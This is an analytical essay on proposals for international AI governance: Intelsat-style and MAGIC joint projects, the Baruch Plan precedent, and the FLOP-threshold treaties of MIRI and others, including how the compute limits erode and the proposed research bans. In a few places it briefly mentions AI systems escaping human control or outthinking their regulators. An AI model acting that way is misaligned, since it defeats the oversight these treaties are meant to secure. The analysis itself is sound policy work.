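The leading state had about 60% of the votes in Intelsat, compared with 4% in CERN. A state that thought it could build superintelligence alone would be unlikely to settle for 4%. The United States could have built the satellites alone too, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that mainly served rich countries. The founders reached agreement within two years of the US law that started the process, partly because there were few of them and they promised to renegotiate later. The permanent terms,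 in force from 1973, capped the US vote at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, whether or not they joined, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to later members, companies and individuals.

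The United States could take most decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition is essential because companies and individuals can buy shares but cannot vote them. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, which is just over two-thirds. The draft treaty omits the founders' consent, so allies who signed it as written could have no veto over any decision.

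Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half the chips would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of each founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centers. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, and two-thirds of those countries would have to agree to unlock them. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them unless the chip keeps them hidden. Brundage noted in 2024 that the protected areas of AI chips were too small for a full-sized model. The encryption plan therefore depends on better chips, and Forethought proposes it only if it is technically feasible.

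The arrangement would be temporary, like the original Intelsat agreement. Members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964 the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it had little to lose by giving up future influence. If AGI widened the US lead in AI, the country would have much less reason to give up influence.

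### An exclusive project

Members of Intelsat for AGI would need permission to train very large models of their own. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter design, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on training runs above a set size everywhere else. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal.

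The consortium would have a single site with no internet connection in a neutral, stable country, perhaps Singapore. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, face prison for revealing secrets, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. They would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. The first products would be specialized scientific tools, because members could share a medical discovery at almost no cost. Any country could join the ban and receive the benefits, but only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work.

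*Taking control* (2023) adopts the same plan and predicts that it would bring AI development under democratic oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues specify what MAGIC would forbid but leave most of the institution undesigned. They give no voting rule through which members could exercise democratic oversight and no formula for sharing the cost. They also set political feasibility aside, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national bans.

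The four designs for building frontier models compare as follows.

| | CERN for AI | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Undecided | Governments and companies | Shareholding states, companies and individuals | International body under a treaty |
| Votes | No fixed rule | None; Washington decides | By shares, with 52% for the United States | No rule given |
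| Funding | Governments and companies, in growing steps | Governments, companies and investors | In proportion to shares | Member states; no formula |
| Chips | One or more secure sites | United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | One neutral site |
| Use of the models | Remote access worldwide; weaker copies in secure data centers | Remote access, or licensed bodies in member countries | Remote access for members and countries that keep the rules | Vetted results shared with members |
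| Security of the weights | RAND's top level before members pool their algorithms | US security agencies guard the site | Encrypted and divided among founders | Isolated network and strict control of staff |

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered international ownership of a dangerous technology before. In early 1946 a US committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others, studied how to control atomic energy. It concluded that inspections alone would never give states security. An inspector who found a uranium plant would have to judge what its owners intended, and national rivalry would turn every such judgment into a dispute. If an international authority owned all the plants, anyone else who had one would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions.

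The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations that June. The authority would have owned and controlled every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the US administration had itself given up any hope it had for the plan. The order of the plan's steps made matters worse. According to the essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the United States would have given up its bombs only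 after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to open its nuclear industry to an international authority while the United States was still the only country with atomic weapons.

A joint AI project would face the same problem if the leading state kept its own models until every other state had submitted. Brundage accepts that a CERN for AI might fail as the Baruch Plan did, but he is somewhat hopeful because AI originated in private companies and its chip supply chain depends on a few firms, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of one essential machine. Zaidi and Dafoe reach nearly the opposite conclusion about supply. They judge that states could control nuclear materials with less disruption to industry than controlling chips would cause. These views can both be right, because few companies can make the chips but far more people want to use them than ever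 wanted uranium.

The episode also gives supporters some encouragement, because the United States made it official policy to offer up its atomic bombs when no other country had any. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals that normally look naive can win serious support in the right circumstances, although some of that support will be cynical.

### Whether a monopoly needs less inspection

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, apply the committee's reasoning to AI. If states only limit what their laboratories may build, the laboratories keep their chips, and inspectors have to check whether each large computation is permitted. If a single international body has all the chips that matter, inspectors mainly need to track where chips go, which they can do without examining anyone's software. This should make the arrangement easier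 for a great power to accept.

The argument works only while dangerous training requires more chips than outsiders own. The Baruch Plan would have taken over uranium mines, but none of the AI proposals would take away every chip that businesses use for ordinary inference, and many of those chips can also train models. Falling compute requirements would also weaken a monopoly, just as they would an inspection agency. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in computer vision, the compute needed to train a given model halves every six months. If that rate held for general models, a training run that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 4 × 10²¹ in four years. A hundred H100s could complete it in just over a day, so tracking large shipments of chips would no longer be enough.

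A joint project with a large enough lead might not need to stop outsiders, provided the danger comes from one side being stronger than the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the European Union together might get so far ahead that even other great powers would give up. Brundage makes a similar case, arguing that the project would have the best engineers and algorithms as well as the most chips. But a lead is not enough where a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself. A model that could help a small group create a deadly virus would be a threat even if the joint project had one a hundred times better. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that global verification would be necessary in that case.

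Intelsat for AGI would need intrusive checks for another reason. It would let members train models above 10²⁷ FLOP if overseers could verify that the models were not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. This is less strict than a complete ban, but overseers would need to find out what a model was learning, which is much harder than finding out how many chips it is running on.

### Power, sovereignty and safety

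Belfield estimates that a joint project might reduce the number of frontier organizations from about four to one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that if progress then became very fast, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. A state or group of states might also capture the project and shut the others out.

Brundage replies that concentrating the technology need not concentrate power over it. For example, electricity companies are often monopolies, but governments make them serve everyone. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country is, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that an international agency might lack the physical means to dominate anyone. These replies are reasonable for moderately capable AI but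 much weaker for superintelligence, because an agency that controlled one could outthink its regulators and might not lack physical means for long.

Physical checks look more useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that each large training run could require digital keys from several major powers. They think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's machines than to their own. A cruder option is to build the project where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. This could work for MAGIC's single neutral site, provided nobody had copied the models, but not for the allied partnership, whose chips would be in the United States.

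Sovereignty is the harder objection to answer. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that they could not replace with another. A joint project would require major powers to hand the technology over, which is a bigger concession than restricting it. Supporters answer that most countries have no control over advanced AI now, so a minority vote would be a gain. That is a good argument for Canada or Japan, but the United States and China would be giving up control they already have.

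The project could also build an unsafe system itself. Without rivals it would have less reason to hurry, but the technical problem of making AI safe would remain, and fewer independent teams would be working on it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They respond that MAGIC would stop whenever it could not prove a model safe, but they don't explain what would count as proof or who would judge it.

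Some designs would speed up AI development. Brundage expects progress to accelerate once members pool their resources. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would accept earlier AGI in return for more control over it. This is a gamble because the project would certainly speed up AI and might not pause it later. The draft treaty doesn't list starting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could order one alone, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

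### Companies that are already ahead

A new international laboratory would start far behind the private ones. It would need their engineers, their algorithms and enormous amounts of money. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Governments could in principle take over the companies, but Belfield estimates that buying them would cost trillions and expects strong legal and political resistance to seizing them.

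Belfield would use the chip supply to draw companies into the partnership. Once the partnership was working well, manufacturers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps for a time exclusively. Companies could join and share the profits, or stay outside and work with older chips. This avoids an outright ban on private frontier models, but it would be slow. The partnership would first have to order chips, complete a pilot and repeat it with a later generation, and Belfield expects each new stage to take one or two years. Meanwhile, the companies would keep buying chips and improving their models.

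Brundage thinks companies might join an international project voluntarily. If governments became alarmed about AI, joining could look better to them than strict regulation or nationalization. The companies would probably need exemptions from competition law, since they would be sharing secrets and coordinating what they built.

Forethought proposes the quickest solution, hiring one or more of the leading companies to do the work, as Intelsat hired manufacturers to build its satellites. The project would then start from the state of the art. But Intelsat's members could tell whether a satellite worked, while the governments in charge of an AI project would depend on the contractor's staff to explain what they had built. If the project hired only one company, it would also give that company the monopoly that the other members had joined to prevent.

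## Treaty limits on how much computing a training run may use

MAGIC would bar everyone outside the consortium from training comparable models, and officials can't enforce that ban without a threshold for which runs are too large. Most draft treaties set the threshold in FLOP. Some also rule out a joint project above it, so nobody could train larger models until the world had learned to do so safely.

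Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, would prefer to limit what a model can do. They settle for FLOP because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, whereas a test of the finished model comes too late if the model is dangerous. The usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data,

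where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 10 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Large runs also need thousands of specialized chips, and a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Biological equipment is harder to police because, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out, the same kind of fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A building full of AI chips is easy to recognize, though inspectors still have to find out what the chips are computing.

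Arms control treaties have long used numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below the tonnage navies already had, so its signatories had to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties, the second because the limit they propose is below the compute used to train many existing models. The comparison is a little loose because tonnage is a property of the warship itself, while FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, and two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in what they can do.

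### The limits in the MIRI agreement

The agreement, first published in November 2025, sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval, and officials monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, further training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

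To get approval, a developer would give an international technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. One American and one Chinese inspector at the data center would both have to agree in writing before the run started. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and could order a pause if it saw worrying behavior.

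Suppose a company wants to train a drug-discovery model with 5 × 10²² FLOP on 1,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that. The run would take about 28 hours, probably less time than the inspectors would need to read the code and sample the data. The company might avoid some of the delay, because the technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other work that it considered safe. An exemption could mean presumed approval for a medium-sized run, or permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

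Some of the definitions are meant to prevent evasion. "Training" includes fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to a particular task, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half a 16-bit one. Scher and colleagues' counting rule uses the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that switching formats never lowers the total. The definitions are less clear about whether runs would be added together if a developer trained the same model many times, using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each time.

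Old models have a separate limit because many of them can no longer be withdrawn. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. The agreement therefore lets people keep running these models and tries only to stop anyone from improving them very much.

### Sixteen chips

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reason for the number lies in how long such a cluster would take to reach each limit. At half of its peak speed, it performs

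16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

The largest legal private cluster would reach 10²² FLOP after 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 15 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP after 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. These figures assume 16-bit numbers. The chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so Scher and colleagues give about a week and two years. Either way, the cluster's owner could secretly do a training run that should have been monitored, but would need years to complete a banned one.

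The rule does not address large sites. A monitored data center with 100,000 H100s could, at the same efficiency, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. Safety there depends entirely on the people and devices monitoring the chips, and on how quickly someone can act on a warning.

A cheat could also split chips into small sets. A hundred sets of 16 H100s, each legal on its own, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if slow connections between them did not slow the training. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job. It also restricts research into training over long distances. But enforcers would have to find the sets first, and Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate. They chose 16 partly because a lower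 limit would be harder to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to eight.

The rule would affect few private individuals. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, and a well-funded university laboratory's cluster has the equivalent of about 16. A laboratory with more would have to move its chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely, as many researchers already do with rented computing power.

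### How far current models exceed the limits

As of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the banned amount. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI. A reader in *New report*, a discussion of the agreement on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest runs take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the limit and would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years. Companies disclose little about their training, so figures for the newest models are guesses, and the largest runs may well have grown since that estimate.

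A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore prohibit all the leading companies from training successors to their best models in the way they trained the last ones. It would even have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was close to the state of the art in August 2025.

### Three other drafts

The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulating those above 10²¹. Developers in the regulated range would have to assess risks, protect their models from theft and admit outside auditors. A cluster of 16 H100s reaches 10²¹ FLOP in about a day and a half, so regulators would have to supervise a great many small projects.

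Miotti's ban also goes further than the MIRI agreement, because it covers possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them. It has no exception for existing models, so, read literally, it would criminalize people who had downloaded one of the larger open models. It is also less precise about counting computation, because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and leaves unclear how to count runs that use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, as large runs now generally do.

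Miotti would separately prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they used. This would cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but officials would need a test for human-level ability to apply it. States would review the limits in Geneva at least once a year, and a future international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Annual review may be too slow. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needed three times the limit at one review could be trained within it by the next.

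*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closer to the MIRI agreement. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and Scher and colleagues later revised the draft. Both texts limit the FLOP in a training run and allow 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, twice the number the book calls clearly safe. The website's draft says that many of its numbers are guesses that need further study. *New report* lists the main changes since that version, including the list of approved methods and a less centralized authority, but mentions no change to the compute limits among them.

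*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which exceeding a compute threshold would trigger an investigation instead of an automatic stop. AI safety institutes in the member countries would set the threshold and could supplement it with other measures. Public-sector testers would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and accredited private firms would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, governments would have to make sure its developer paused.

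It is hard to know when that point has come. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises when they determine that it does. Many tests will establish neither, and the treaty needs a rule for those cases. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for more decisive evidence, a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts create a biological weapon. A government would find it hard to dismiss a positive result. But the trial would cover only one danger, and testers cannot easily design a similar one for a model that might escape human control.

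It is also not settled how bad a risk must be to count as "unacceptable". The treaty proposal points to nuclear power, where the US regulator has set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 a year that a reactor core will be damaged. Engineers can estimate that chance by studying how pumps and valves fail. AI safety institutes have no comparable method, so at first they would have to define "unacceptable" by agreement among themselves.

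The extent of the pause is also uncertain. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a plan to pause AI once its risks have become unacceptable, which suggests a general halt, but the treaty's provisions require a pause only for the model that the institutes have judged too risky. If a second company were training a similar model a month behind the first, a general halt would stop both companies, while a pause on the first model alone would let the second company take the lead.

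The four texts compare as follows.

| | Compute limits | Scope | What stops a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Regulation above 10²¹ FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Development, possession and use, civilian or military | Crossing 10²⁴, or building human-level AI by any means |
| *If Anyone Builds It* draft | Limits in FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Training, chips and some research | Crossing a limit |
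| Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of old models; 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Training, chips and some research | Crossing a limit, a refusal by either inspector, or a pause order |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Set and revised by AI safety institutes | Development, civilian or military | A finding of unacceptable risk |

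Other campaigners have proposed different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and cap the laboratory's own runs at 2.5 × 10²⁵. The campaign group PauseAI would regulate models above 10²⁵, and also considers their number of weights and expected abilities. Lawmakers have generally set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible systemic risk, and an order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. Governments can be less cautious about where they set these thresholds because the rules impose duties on developers rather than bans. Still, the highest of all these figures is 1,000 times the lowest, which suggests that choosing them involves a lot of guesswork.

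### Whether compute measures danger

Compute is useful as a warning sign because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, though this pattern could weaken. Scholefield and colleagues compare compute with other things a treaty might measure and conclude that it is the best "initial filter" for finding models that need a closer look. The number of weights rises along with compute and is harder to monitor. Nobody has a standard way to score the quality of training data or to express a model's design as a number.

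When a compute threshold is used only to select models for testing, some mistakes are tolerable, because a harmless model above the threshold just has to go through the tests. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, even a harmless one, unless its developer gets an exemption. It would not check models trained with less than 10²² FLOP, so a dangerous one could be built without review. Their case for using compute therefore depends more heavily on the size of a training run being a good guide to the model's abilities than the case for using it to select models for testing does.

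#### Computing after training

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, give better answers when they spend longer working on a question. That work is inference, which doesn't count towards the limits. Someone could give a permitted model a thousand times as much computing for each problem.

Scher and colleagues accept that this weakens the agreement. They propose stopping early, before anyone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone, because inspectors can check that nobody is training a new model much more easily than they can check how an old one is being used. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved considerably since then, so a treaty signed at the end of 2026 might need controls on inference from its first day, and Scher and colleagues expect those to be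 more intrusive. The 16-chip rule would help a little, since it restricts inference outside monitored sites as much as training.

#### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Developers now improve many models through reinforcement learning after the main part of their training. The MIRI agreement counts this as training and limits it to 10²³ FLOP for old models, but it is unclear whether an old model could become dangerous within that limit. A rough indication comes from DeepSeek, which made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. The difference is around ten times the limit, although rounding could account for a good part of it. The limit would probably have prevented R1, but it might not prevent an equally large improvement by someone with a better method. The drafters list more efficient fine-tuning among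 the discoveries that could endanger the agreement, and they rely on restricting research to prevent such discoveries.

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one, which can make the small model much better than its own training compute would suggest. The larger model produces those answers through inference, which the MIRI definitions do not count. The agreement would let people keep running old frontier models, so there would be plenty of models to distill from. For runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see the training data and could refuse methods, including ways of generating data, that were not on the approved list. Smaller runs would not face this check. However, distillation mostly passes on abilities that the larger model already has, so it is more likely to spread existing dangers to cheap hardware than to produce superintelligence.

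#### Where the danger begins

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. A reader in *New report* cited a figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and argued that runs of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe, so the agreement could safely allow more compute. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, and the aim were for a private cluster to need about 50 years to train a model that matches today's frontier, the limit could be 64 H100s instead of 16.

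One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from starting at 5 × 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁴, and that the chips would run twice as fast as the reader had assumed if they used 8-bit numbers. The allowance for better algorithms also looks too small. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they improve tenfold in about two years, and the reader's calculation had to hold for 50 years. The drafters hope to slow that improvement by restricting research, but they cannot count on stopping it.

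The world has lived with models trained on far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so catastrophe does not begin at that amount with the methods of 2025. Scher and colleagues do not claim that it does. They chose a low limit to leave room for better algorithms, and because a limit that is too low deprives people of some benefits until officials raise it, while one that is too high might be a mistake that nobody can correct. This is a good reason for caution, but it supports 10²³ or 10²² as readily as 10²⁴. To choose among them, a government would have to know what people would lose under each lower limit.

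### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They do not estimate those costs in money. Doing so would be difficult partly because the largest losses would be things that nobody had invented yet.

Much AI use and development could continue under the treaty. People could keep using existing models, and factories could make chips to run them. With inspectors' approval, companies could fix faults in an old model by training it further, using up to 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in just over two days. The exemptions would also let developers keep improving specialized systems for driving or diagnosis.

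The limits would stop progress, possibly for decades, in general-purpose models, which become better at many kinds of work at once. If such models would have sped up medical research, some people would die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have learned to cure, and an exemption for medical AI would prevent only some of these deaths. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence could help against other dangers, and the halt would delay that help too.

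Safety research would also suffer. One participant in *New report* thinks banning AI research is a mistake because safety researchers need capable models, both as assistants and as subjects for experiments. Another replies that government researchers who need more compute could ask the international body for it. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but before researchers could study a model more capable than any in existence, someone would have to train it, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

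How serious this loss is depends on how useful such models would be. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could quickly solve the safety problems of superintelligence, and they think more capable ones would be dangerous to build. Their critic believes developers could control somewhat stronger models well enough to get valuable work from them. If the critic is right, a long ban would waste some of the time it was meant to provide.

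The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would put off most of these costs, since companies could keep training until the institutes found a model too risky. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because no one can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. By the time a tester finds it, the model already exists, and someone may have copied its weights.

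## Choosing which research to slow and which to speed up

A compute limit grows weaker as researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. To keep the limit effective, governments have to slow some research as well as some computing. This again raises Brundage's question about Bostrom's principle: which technologies should a government slow, which should it speed up, and how?

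### How a compute limit erodes

If compute requirements fall threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, their limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters will not give the same assurance for long. After t years, it would have to fall to

16 ÷ 3^t,

which is about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two. After four years the limit would be about a fifth of one H100, roughly the capacity of a home computer with a top gaming graphics card, and a few years later it would reach ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

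The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and t is the number of years since a starting date. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The constants a and b are the yearly rates at which better algorithms make each weight and each piece of data more effective. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. The best estimate of this halving time was 8.4 months, which means the compute needed falls about 2.7-fold a year.

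That estimate has a range of about 5 to 14 months. After two years, the 16 chips would have to shrink to 5 at the 14-month rate and to half a chip at the 5-month rate. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main part of training, such as better fine-tuning, so it probably understates the total improvement.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on the scale of the training run. Ten years of 2.7-fold annual gains would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20,000, but for runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP the paper estimates a factor of perhaps 20. It also found that progress came in jumps. At the 2023 level of compute, which the paper puts at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 72% of the gains (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language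 models. The first finding is little comfort to treaty drafters, because that 2023 level is just above the threshold for monitoring. The second suggests that a body that lowered its limits by a fixed ratio each year could be too strict for a long time and then suddenly far too lax.

The pace has probably changed since those studies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, drew on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying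 that this evidence could help other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than capabilities did, because growth in training compute, the other source of progress, did not accelerate. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast as before. If the old rate was threefold a year, doubling the pace makes it ninefold, and the 16 chips would have to become 2 within one year instead of two. But this is the pace inside a company with huge data centers for experiments, which a treaty would restrict.

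That restriction might do a good deal of the work. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half once one counts the extra compute that researchers had for experiments. The calculation uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth while keeping the same labour would reduce progress to about 35% of its former rate. A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability would become about 1.5-fold, so a 16-chip limit would have to shrink to 7 chips after two years. Officials could slow research this way without judging what anyone was studying. But the limit would still become less effective over time, and Scher and colleagues want it to last for decades if necessary.

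### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The agreement therefore restricts research directly. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train;
- ways to train models across scattered sites, or to evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

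The technical body would class each activity as either "controlled", meaning researchers could continue under supervision, or "banned". A country could not fund, publish, teach or host banned research, even if most of the work took place abroad. The restrictions could extend to other approaches to AI, such as imitating the brain, if they began to look promising. Scher and colleagues worry that these approaches might need far less compute than current methods.

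Research on specific applications would remain legal, and the draft encourages it. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

The list of approved training methods makes compliance with the ban easier to check. Inspectors could refuse an unfamiliar method without having to show that it was dangerous. An unfamiliar method would also be a clue that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

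The other checks concern people. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and received reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors inside organizations that used to develop AI. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting a violation.

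Whether this is practical depends on how many people could do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six major models and estimated that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. An agency could get to know 5,000 people, and governments could pay many of them to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center began doing this for former Soviet nuclear scientists in 1994. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, far less than companies spend on data centers.

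Those numbers become less reassuring as AI takes over more of the research. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put the benefit of their internal models at about 12 times their normal output. A group too small for an intelligence agency to notice could then do work that once took a large laboratory, and interviewing its few members would reveal little. Scher and colleagues already considered small projects on ordinary hardware the hardest to detect. Enforcing the ban would therefore require monitoring what existing models do in data centers, as well as tracking scientists.

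### Scientific freedom and the dividing line

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated freedom of speech.

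An AI ban would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy did. Governments produced most nuclear secrets, whereas the methods behind AI are in textbooks, and about 4.8 million students have taken one popular online AI course. Cryptography is a closer and less encouraging precedent. The United States regulated its export as a weapon until 1996, and every web browser now uses it.

The most favorable precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens. They chose the restrictions themselves and described particular experiments, so a biologist could tell whether a plan was allowed. The AI draft instead relies on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", which leave a researcher less sure of what is allowed. The researcher could ask the authorities for a ruling,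 but would have to reveal the idea to get one.

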